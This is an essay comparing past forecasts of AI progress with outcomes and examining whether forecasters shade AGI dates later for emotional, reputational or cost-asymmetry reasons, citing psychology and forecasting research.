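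Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, because the superforecasters did better on other subjects. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups were far too optimistic about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the experts more so. The superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts about both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate for climate technology but less accurate for AI. Their result in AI may therefore owe more to a general habit of caution than to particular mistakes about language models.

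A sample of educated volunteers from the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile, but the Institute doesn't give a separate score for their AI forecasts. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but still no better than that rule. This favours trend-based forecasts of AI over intuition, although many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly, which any trend rule would predict well.

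*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Institute's later panel, which has 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Few of the panel's questions have final answers yet, but AI has already passed some of the levels that the panel forecast for later dates.

In November and December 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best system to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025, which matched the forecast for 2030 about five years early.

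This is less dramatic given how few problems there were. According to a reader's comment under the article, the set had 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had solved one each, three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than all of them combined.

In spring 2026 the panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

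| Group | 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports all these forecasts as medians. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach 8 hours in October 2026, and at seven months, in February 2027. All three groups' forecasts were later than both dates, the public's by a decade. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts this time, so they seem to have corrected some of their earlier caution.

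### A group that got most benchmarks right

Forecasters who followed AI closely and expected fast progress did better. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 replied. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

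| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
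| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one, for SWE-bench Verified, was too high. That forecast may have had little chance of coming true, because some of the benchmark's tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI's audit, which The Decoder reported in 2026, found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined, or about 16% of all the problems in the benchmark.

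Respondents forecast only about half the actual revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, but their forecasts would still have been too low with the true figure of about $6.4 billion. Many seem to have expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the true starting figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

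### Todd's comparison in October 2026

In the most recent broad comparison, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) argues that over the previous 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were usually too optimistic. He says he also underestimated it, partly because he doubted that the faster trend since 2024 would last.

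| Measure | Forecast | Outcome according to Todd |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
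| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Solving a famous open maths problem | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath figure for 2025 agrees with Epoch AI's, but Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The 94% may therefore come from a different set of problems from the one Todd made his forecast about. A correction could raise scores by a few points or a few tens of points, but it could explain the whole rise from 40% to 94% in nine months only if most of the problems that AI had failed were faulty.

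The score for LiveCodeBench Pro is less certain. Todd gives 53% and the Forecasting Research Institute gives 33%, both above Todd's forecast of 23%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two scores may refer to different sets. On a set of 15 problems, the difference would be three problems.

Todd also lists forecasts that were about right or may prove too high. He predicted that the leading companies' annualised revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and now thinks this may be too optimistic, though still within the range he gave. His forecast of a 6-hour time horizon seemed on track. By his own count, three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range and two were much too slow.

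"Almost everyone" is too strong, because the AI Digest's respondents predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score to within a point. Also, someone who picks forecasts to revisit after a run of surprises is likely to remember the surprising ones. But the tournament and the expert panel had fixed lists of questions, and their AI forecasts show the same tendency.

### The surprise in mathematics

Mathematics produced the largest errors. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected AI to win the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students, in 35 years and to prove and generate top theorems in 50, or about 2066. By December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, in about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing this by the end of 2027.

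In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians had not formally validated the proof when Todd wrote in late October, and he thought validation could take several years. If the proof is right, the median researcher's forecast was about 28 years too late.

The broader advance doesn't depend on that proof. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It also reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. A machine-checked proof rules out most mistakes in the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and that the problem mattered.

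Other groups had also expected slower progress. Murphy and colleagues report that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, came closer when he said in 2025 that he expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year. The AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin was too early, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, he missed by about nine months, compared with almost three decades for the median researcher.

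Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing original mathematics. The gap turned out to be small, at least in a field where AI can check its own work. This result is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly.

### Forecasts that came too early

Company leaders made the opposite mistake. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. The blogger jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions each year in posts such as *2025 in AI predictions*, marked this as false, arguing that lines of code are the wrong measure. One reader replied that Amodei may have meant lines of code, but was probably still wrong. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Eight months after the deadline, even one of the companies that use AI most had not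 reported reaching 90%.

Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. jessicata judged this mostly false, but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. In 2025 Musk said that AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and would come in 2026 "for sure". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, expected agents that could act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026. The longest time horizon METR had measured by May 2026 was at least 16 hours at 50% success.

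Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, made a more precise forecast about agents that did better. He expected models to work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours on METR's tests in February at a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best model had reached only 3.1 hours by May, so his prediction came true at 50% but not at 80%.

jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated AI, the reverse of Todd's result. The two collections contain different kinds of people. Those who volunteer a striking prediction for next year usually expect AI to be impressive, whereas a survey also includes people who expect little. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they promise in six months takes between six and 18. Applied to Hassabis's estimate of October 2026, that AGI is two to three years away,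 the rule would give any date from late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody has tested the rule over periods that long.

The AI Futures Project graded its own April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, in more detail. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at roughly 65% of the scenario's.

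The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. SWE-bench Verified scores were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, so the rise was less than a fifth of the one predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario. The forecasters' published curve for METR's 80% time horizon contained an error. The time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace on that curve, but at 1.04 times the pace their model should have given.

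In a re-grading published in August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise comes from new data and part from dropping older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which progress had been slow. They judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 "more of a miss" than its early-2026 chapter, because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects.

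The grade depends heavily on how much AI speeds up software research, which nobody can observe directly. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that this part scored only 17% mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up in April 2025, when the scenario begins. By November, after METR's investigation at Anthropic, the same group considered the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The estimate could hardly have moved from far behind the scenario to well ahead of it within a few months unless it was very uncertain.

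*AI 2027* has AI fully automating coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and becoming superintelligent by the end of that year. At 65% of that pace, full automation of coding would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. At 70% it would arrive in October 2027, and at 90% in March 2027. Someone who thought the scenario absurd in 2025 would not have expected progress to be this close to it. Todd also notes that the scenario described its authors' most likely course of events, which comes earlier than their median, so they should have expected somewhat slower progress.

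The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its one-year predictions since 2018. The grades show how often a forecast can be right about direction but wrong about timing.

| Predictions | Hits | Partly right | Misses | Score with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | 31 | 8 | 20 | 59% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 45% |
| All | 33 | 13 | 23 | 57% |

The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and says its misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, which happened later. The predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Its 48% hit rate could be excellent if the events were unlikely or poor if they were likely. Among predictions up to 2024, 75% of those on industry and 63% of those on research were graded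 correct, but only 38% of those on investment and geopolitics.

### From milestones to strong AGI

A forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores without setting the date of strong AGI too late, because the date also depends on how closely those scores track the abilities AI still lacks. People who agree about the scores disagree about that. Ege Erdil expects full automation later than Lifland does mainly because he trusts benchmarks less as a guide to it.

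In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin too small to be meaningful. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had no clear relation to participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Neither result supports choosing between groups' AGI dates based on which group best predicted recent milestones.

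The economy has also changed much less than benchmark scores. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while, and AI has not changed GDP or employment much since. Most forecasters expect this to continue. Mittal, Ceppas de Castro and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public about the American economy in 2030. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI, annual growth of 2.5% and only a small fall in labour force participation, about what an ageing population would cause anyway.

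Revenue is the main exception, because it measures what customers will pay and it beat nearly every forecast. This shows that AI became useful much faster than most forecasters expected. But $100 billion a year is only about a thousandth of world output, and strong AGI could do work worth hundreds of times as much.

How far to move a late date depends on why the forecaster chose it. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, 24 years after the survey. If they underestimated the speed of everything that leads to AGI by a factor of two, AGI would take 12 years instead and arrive in 2038. If they chose 2050 because they think learning on the job requires an idea no one has had yet, the surprise on LiveCodeBench Pro is little reason to change the date. The Institute publishes the median but not the mix of reasons behind it, so the right correction is somewhere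 between zero and 12 years.

The AGI forecasts from the 2022 tournament look harder to defend. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" as 2060 and the experts' as 2046. The tournament's definition was close to the one in the Metaculus question on the first general AI system, but easier to meet because it required no robot. Metaculus users' median for the harder question was then 2040, and by October 2026 it had moved to November 2030. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070, which shows how much their answers depended on the definition.

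The tournament's next group of questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance, and the median of the five AI experts who answered was 9%. If he has said so, their Brier scores will be 0.98 and 0.83. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, both almost perfect, even though the experts thought the event nine times as likely as the superforecasters did.

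## Forecasting a late date to be pleasantly surprised

Most forecasters who put AI milestones too late probably believed their dates. But someone who hopes for strong AGI and thinks the evidence points to 2032 may still say 2038, or try to expect it then, so that they will be delighted if it comes in 2033 and not disappointed if it still hasn't come in 2036.

Forecasting a late date to be pleasantly surprised is a kind of shading, which means stating a date that differs from one's own median forecast. Some people who do it say 2038 but still privately believe 2032. Others try to believe 2038 themselves, which is much harder.

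A forecaster can give a late date without shading it. Toby Ord also names 2038, but as his actual median, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. Ege Erdil's late date for full automation reflects his doubts about benchmarks. Offering an even bet would show whether a date is shaded. Ord should be indifferent to an even bet on whether transformative AI arrives by 2038. Someone who says 2038 but holds the lognormal forecast with a median of late 2032 should be eager to bet that AGI arrives by 2038, because that forecast gives it a chance of about 81%.

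### How surprise changes the pleasure of a result

Experimental evidence supports the idea that good news feels better when expectations are low. In *Decision Affect Theory*, Mellers, Schwartz and colleagues (1997) had 67 students in Berkeley play gambles on a computer. A pie chart showed the odds, a pointer spun, and the students rated their feelings about the result from −50 (extremely disappointed) to 50 (extremely elated). They thought they were playing for real money, but everyone received the same payment.

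The students rated winning $56.70 at 36 on average when the chance of winning had been 94%, and at 46 when it had been 9%. They rated losing the same amount at −35 when the loss was likely and −45 when it was unlikely. An unexpected win of $5.40 pleased them more than an expected win of $9.70.

Mellers and her co-authors describe the feeling about a result with a formula:

feeling = a × [u + g × (1 − s)] + b

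In this formula, u is the value of the result, and s is how likely the person thought it was. g is positive if the result was better than the alternative and negative if it was worse, and a and b convert the total into points on the rating scale. In a second experiment, with 47 people, the best fit for gambles with two possible results had an a of 0.71 and a g of 29 for the better result and −41 for the worse one, so disappointment weighed more than elation.

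These numbers give a rough idea of how much shading could be worth. Suppose the evidence supports a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2032, and a hopeful person treats arrival by then as a win. If they expect exactly 50%, surprise contributes on average

0.5 × 0.5 × 29 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 41 = −3

If they manage to expect only 20% while the true chance remains 50%, it contributes

0.5 × 0.8 × 29 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 41 = 7.5

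Multiplying the difference by 0.71 gives about 7.5 points. For comparison, winning $32 and losing $32 at even odds were 69 points apart. Lower expectations always score higher on this formula, so expecting AGI never to come would score highest. The real benefit could be quite different, since nobody has shown that the formula applies to anything like AGI.

Shepperd and McNulty (2002), in *The Affective Consequences of Expected and Unexpected Outcomes*, called the gambling study highly artificial and used a more realistic situation. They told 90 students that they would test themselves for an enzyme deficiency linked to serious pancreatic disease. The deficiency was fictitious. They told some students that their risk was low and others that it was high, and each student then opened an envelope containing a random result. The table gives the students' average mood afterwards, on a scale from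 6 to 42.

| Result | Expected good news | Expected bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 32.7 | 36.1 |
| Bad news | 20.1 | 23.3 |

Students who had expected bad news felt better about either result. But the expectation changed their mood by only about 3 points, while the result itself changed it by about 13.

The computer set participants' expectations in one study by displaying the odds, and the experimenter set them in the other by lying about the risk. A forecaster who shades a date later in order to be pleasantly surprised has to talk themselves into expecting less than the evidence supports, which no participant had to do.

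### Lowering expectations before the news

People do sometimes lower their expectations. In 1996 James Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez asked students to predict an exam score on four occasions. According to *Forsaking Optimism* (Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd, 2006), the predictions were too high a month before the exam, realistic after the students took it, and too low moments before the professor handed back the papers.

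The same researchers asked students about their first salary after graduation. Only those about to graduate lowered their estimates as graduation approached, and University of Florida's *Impending Graduation Leads Seniors To Brace For The Worst* (1996) adds that, among them, the ones looking for work did so. These students probably learned what employers were paying, and their new estimates were more accurate. The salary study is therefore poor evidence that people lower their expectations to protect their feelings. The exam study is better evidence, because the students learned nothing new in the last hour. But the review by Carroll and colleagues suggests that nervous students may instead have taken their nerves as a sign that they had done badly.

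Psychologists also describe a more deliberate habit, defensive pessimism, in which capable people expect to do badly and use the worry to prepare. In *Anticipatory and Post Hoc Cushioning Strategies*, Norem and Cantor (1986) screened 1,027 students and chose 35 optimists and 34 defensive pessimists, all with good grades. Before a test with anagrams, the optimists predicted about 7.5 on an 11-point scale and the pessimists about 6.7, but the two groups did equally well. The experimenters then falsely told half of each group that they had scored above average and the other half that they had scored below.

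The pessimists were no happier with success than the optimists, so the data show no extra pleasure from a pleasant surprise. On a scale of 1 to 7, average satisfaction after the first round was 4.70 for successful pessimists and 4.66 for successful optimists. After failure, it was 2.82 for pessimists and 3.17 for optimists, a difference that was not statistically significant. Norem and Cantor still think that low expectations cushioned the pessimists, because optimists who failed protected themselves by saying they had little control over the result, and the pessimists didn't need to. That interpretation is reasonable, but it concerns only self-esteem after failure.

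Later studies disagree about whether low expectations help. *Anticipating One's Troubles* (Golub, Gilbert and Wilson, 2009) found in two laboratory experiments and a field study that people who expected something bad felt worse while they waited, but that their expectations had no measurable effect on how they felt after the event. *The costs of optimism and the benefits of pessimism* (2010) reported nearly the opposite for exam scores. Students who had predicted higher scores felt no better just before they got their results and felt worse afterwards, even controlling for their actual scores.

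The students in the 2010 study chose their own predictions, so those who predicted high scores may have differed in other ways, for example by caring more about the exam. Golub and colleagues could also have missed a small effect like the one in the enzyme experiment. More recent work suggests that both sides are partly right. *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* found that, in real, high-stakes settings, expecting the worst softened the first reaction to a disappointing result, but only briefly. Expecting the worst also made people learn less from the result, so they remained more uncertain about the next one.

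### From exams to an event years away

The experiments mostly cover waits of minutes to weeks. *No evidence for short-timescale temporal declines in expectations within a controlled cognitive task* found that expectations did not fall during gambles lasting about 12 seconds, so the effect does not appear at every timescale. None of these studies followed people waiting several years for one event.

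The studies' findings about distant events count against the idea that forecasters choose late dates so they can be pleasantly surprised. A month before the exam, the students were too optimistic, and Carroll and colleagues explain that people can safely be hopeful while nothing is about to prove them wrong. On this evidence, we would expect someone who hopes for AGI in 2032 to lean towards an early date when forecasting in 2026, and to start expecting delays only when AGI seems very close. In 1996, Shepperd advised people to predict the worst "just before hearing the news".

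Over a long wait, even a slightly worse mood can also outweigh the pleasure of a surprise. Suppose an early arrival brings 7.5 extra points of pleasure and the effect lasts a month, which is generous for a surprise. A six-year wait is about 73 times as long, so an average loss of about 0.1 points during the wait would cancel the gain. *Ready for the Worst* (2022) describes worse mood during the wait as a consistent finding, although the 2010 exam study did not find it.

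People may also brace less for disappointment when they hope for a gain than when they fear a loss. In another of Shepperd's experiments, students heard that a university error meant a quarter of them would soon get a $78 bill. Students who were short of money thought they were more likely than others to get one. When the error meant a $78 refund instead, both groups put their chances at about 25%. If AGI is like the refund to people who hope for it, they have little reason to push their forecasts later, and people who fear AGI have more reason to expect it early.

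An exam also gives a definite result, while AGI may arrive so gradually that nobody can name the day. Someone who follows the field will have revised their expectations many times by then, so most of the surprise would come earlier, from reports such as METR's in November 2026.

*Causes and Consequences of Expectation Trajectories* is the closest study of a public event. It surveyed Californians five times, during the month before the state's 2010 vote on legalising cannabis and after the vote. Well-informed voters tended to lower their expectations that the measure would pass. The measure failed, so these voters may simply have been following the news.

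### The difficulty of believing a shaded date

To be pleasantly surprised, a forecaster has to actually believe the event will come later. In Mellers and her co-authors' formula, s is the probability the person actually holds, and announcing a different one doesn't change it. A forecaster who says 2038 but knows the evidence supports 2032 still gives AGI a 50% chance by 2032, and will be no more surprised if it arrives that year than if they had said 2032. In the same way, people who set a watch ten minutes fast to avoid being late soon learn to subtract the ten minutes.

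Carroll and colleagues argue that people think of a range of plausible results and choose one point in it as their best guess. Moving that point is not self-deception as long as it stays within the range. A student who could plausibly score anything from 70 to 83 may expect 78 one week and 72 the next. Similarly, a forecaster whose median date for AGI is late 2032 could keep in mind early 2037, the date by which their forecast gives AGI a 75% chance.

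This is honest, but the formula gives it almost no benefit. The forecaster now has a 75% chance of being pleased, but they also know it, so surprise contributes

0.75 × 0.25 × 29 − 0.25 × 0.75 × 41 = −2.25

With the 2032 date it was −3. Once converted to the rating scale, the improvement is half a point, compared with 7.5 points for someone who truly believes the chance by 2032 is only 20%. Nearly all the calculated benefit of shading therefore comes from believing something false.

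Some people might manage to believe in a late date, for instance by avoiding news about AI or by repeating the date until it feels right. Norem and Cantor doubted that even practised pessimists could keep expecting failure indefinitely. They suggested that after a long run of good results, a person may no longer be able to believe in failure. A hopeful person who follows AI is in a similar position, since progress has beaten most forecasts for several years.

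A late date stated in public can still surprise listeners, who don't know that the speaker shaded it, but they may make plans based on it. Carroll and colleagues also mention people who predict the worst, without necessarily believing it, because they fear that optimism will bring bad luck.

### Whether AI forecasters do this

There appears to be no study of whether AI forecasters push their dates later so that they can be pleasantly surprised, and no prominent forecaster appears to have given this as a reason. The motive is familiar from everyday sayings such as "don't get your hopes up", so it is plausible that some people apply it to AI. But this doesn't show how many do or by how many years they move their dates.

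Public forecasts show little sign that people give late dates in order to be pleasantly surprised. If the motive were strong, people who look forward to AGI should give later dates than others with the same information. Yet company leaders, who mostly describe AGI as a great benefit, give some of the earliest dates and have often been too early. But they also have products to sell, so they could be shading their dates later in private without anyone noticing. Ordinary people who hope for AGI might be better subjects, but surveys rarely ask respondents both when they expect it and whether they want it.

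Forecasting sites discourage shading because it worsens a forecaster's expected score. Someone who believes an event has a 50% chance and enters 20% can expect a Brier score of 0.34 instead of 0.25, where lower is better. Researchers could measure shading by paying people for accurate probabilities, asking the same people what date they would tell a friend, and checking whether those who hope for AGI tell friends later dates than their paid forecasts imply.

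### Two people with the same forecast

Suppose Anna and Ben both hold the lognormal forecast with a median of late 2032. Anna is ill and hopes AGI will speed up the search for a cure. Ben is a translator and fears it will end his career. They agree on all the evidence, including the evidence about chips and algorithms.

Anna and Ben share a forecast that gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by mid-2030 and a 75% chance by early 2037. Anna would be disappointed by a delay, so she prepares for one and says early 2037. Ben would be pleased by a delay, so he prepares for an early arrival and says mid-2030. Because their dates are more than six years apart, a listener would think they disagreed about the technology. If AGI arrives at the end of 2032, it will be earlier than Anna's date and later than Ben's, so both will be pleased, provided they had really come to believe their dates.

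Anna and Ben could both fairly call their dates conservative. Anna promises less than the evidence supports, while Ben guards against danger, as an engineer does by assuming a heavier load than a bridge will probably carry. Ord uses the word in Anna's sense in his essay for Forethought, where "more conservative voices" are those who stress that AI will more likely take 10 to 20 years than just a few. A safety official who asked for a conservative estimate would probably want a cautiously early date for planning. A report that calls 2030 or 2037 "a conservative estimate" is therefore ambiguous unless it also gives the median.

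Many people both hope for AGI and fear it. Someone who wants its benefits but thinks researchers need ten more years to make it safe would, like Ben, welcome a delay for now. Once the safety work was finished, the same person might feel like Anna. Guessing which way forecasters shade their dates from their general attitude to AI is therefore risky.

### Planning for the whole range of dates

Ord, who is writing about plans, objects to choosing a convenient date even if it is plausible. Carroll and colleagues see no self-deception in such a choice, but they are writing about feelings. Ord compares this choice to that of a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting within a year. The mayor would be irresponsible to carry on as if it couldn't erupt, even though the experts also consider it credible that it won't.

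He thinks people should plan for the whole range of dates instead. His example is Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, which gave transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. The next term is the most likely, but a government that prepared only for that case would be wrong almost two times out of three. Waiting until the date becomes clear doesn't help, because by then only hurried measures will be possible.

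Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society put more effort into preparing for early dates than the probabilities alone would justify, because the world is least ready for them. This provides the caution that Ben wants without moving the forecast away from the evidence.

Ord also defends slow projects. A book takes about five years from the first plan to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option needs five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI. Founding a research field or an organisation can take as long, and he thinks people working on AI risk probably neglect such projects.

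The same calculation shows what happens if Anna and Ben plan with their shaded dates. Suppose each treats the shaded date as the median of an otherwise similar forecast, and a five-year project is worth nothing if AGI arrives before the project is finished. The last two columns compare this project with a quick one worth 1.

| Median used for planning | Chance that AGI takes longer than five years | Long project worth 1.5 if finished in time | Long project worth 2 if finished in time |
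|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2030 (Ben) | 33% | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Late 2032 (the evidence) | 59% | 0.89 | 1.18 |
| Early 2037 (Anna) | 82% | 1.22 | 1.63 |

The evidence justifies starting the long project if it would be worth 2, but not if it would be worth 1.5. Anna starts it in both cases and Ben in neither, so each makes one mistake. They can avoid these mistakes by planning without the shaded dates, but then they still believe the 2032 date and lose most of the surprise they were hoping for.

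## Reputation, unequal costs and slow updating

Anna and Ben changed their dates because of how they wanted to feel. Forecasters can also give late dates because predicting too early would harm them more than predicting too late, because an early date would look strange to colleagues, or because they are slow to take in new evidence. Other pressures, such as the need to raise money, can lead them to give dates that are too early.

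### When one error costs more than the other

A researcher who predicts AGI by 2032 may lose credibility if the year passes without it. Predicting 2045 is less risky, because if AGI arrives in 2032, few people will check old forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is *a* for each year a date is too early and *b* for each year it is too late. The date with the lowest expected penalty then usually differs from the forecaster's median.

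Imagine moving the stated date one day later. If AGI arrives after that date, the forecast is now a day less early, which saves a day's worth of *a*. If AGI arrives before it, the forecast is a day further out, which adds a day's worth of *b*. Let p be the forecaster's probability that AGI arrives by the stated date. Moving the date later pays as long as

(1 − p) × a > p × b

As the date moves later, p rises, and the two sides become equal when p = a/(a + b). The forecaster minimizes expected loss by naming the date by which they think AGI has that probability of arriving. Statisticians call this date a quantile, and *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general form of the result.

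The table applies the formula to the lognormal example, in which the median is late 2032.

| Cost of a year too early, compared with a year too late | Probability of AGI by the stated date | Stated date |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 25% | Mid-2030 |
| Equal | 50% | Late 2032 |
| Double | 67% | Mid-2035 |
| Three times | 75% | Early 2037 |
| Nine times | 90% | Late 2043 |

A forecaster for whom predicting too early is three times as bad as predicting too late would therefore believe in late 2032 but report early 2037. If the penalty is 1 for each year too late and 3 for each year too early, the expected penalty is 11.8 for late 2032 and 9.9 for early 2037. Moving the date by more than four years reduces the expected penalty by only about a sixth.

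Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for people who forecast AI, and if their values can be chosen freely, the formula can justify almost any date. It also assumes that the penalty grows steadily with the size of the error. But critics may only care whether the date has passed. Missing by a month would then be as embarrassing as missing by ten years, and the safest choice would be a date too distant for anyone to check.

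Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who point out that people asked for their "best prediction" may report a mean, a median, a mode or some other quantile, since "best" is left undefined. His own simulation shows how misleading it can then be to compare forecasters. A statistician who knew the exact process behind a volatile asset price predicted its mean every day, while a pessimist always predicted 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error was slightly smaller, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median here was less than half the mean. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking for a specific quantile. Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys do ask for specific probabilities or quantiles, but journalists interviewing executives usually don't.

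A forecaster who gives a later date than their own model implies is not necessarily shading it. In August 2026 Eli Lifland gave a later date for the automated coder than his group's model implied, to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and the later date was his real median. Lifland and colleagues report that he had done the same in 2025, when he gave 2030 for a similar milestone although the model's date was December 2028, and that he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. For AI that beats top experts at everything, he adjusted the other way, giving an earlier date than the model's.

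### Staying near the consensus, or standing out

Economists have studied how concern for reputation affects professional forecasts of growth and inflation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2004), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, start from an honest forecaster, who combines the general view with private evidence, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If the general view is that AGI will arrive in 2040, a forecaster's own evidence points to 2030, and both deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 2035.

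Now suppose the forecaster mainly wants to look well informed. Good forecasters have evidence that points close to the true date, and this forecaster's best guess at that date is 2035. The forecaster therefore wants the audience to think the evidence pointed to 2035, when it actually pointed to 2030. An audience that expects honesty will assume that the stated date is halfway between the forecaster's evidence and the consensus of 2040, so the forecaster says mid-2037. Concern for reputation has moved the stated date two and a half years towards the consensus.

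Shading works only on a naive audience. If listeners know that forecasters shade their dates, they allow for it, and the forecasters gain nothing. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasts are then no longer biased towards the consensus, but are vaguer and less informative than honest ones.

A contest with one winner has the opposite effect. Few people share the prize for a correct forecast far from the consensus, so competitors give their private evidence more weight than it deserves. The forecaster in the example would give a date between 2030 and 2035. Podcast guests and newsletter writers compete for attention in a similar way.

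Evidence from economics gives little support to the idea that forecasters cautiously follow the crowd. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested models in which forecasters imitate able colleagues' typical pattern of predictions. The data contradicted the models, because the forecasts were biased in the directions typical of forecasters with large errors. They thought ordinary errors of judgement explained the bias better than strategy did. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster Misbehavior*, found that individual forecasters of American GDP and inflation reacted too strongly to new information, including public information.

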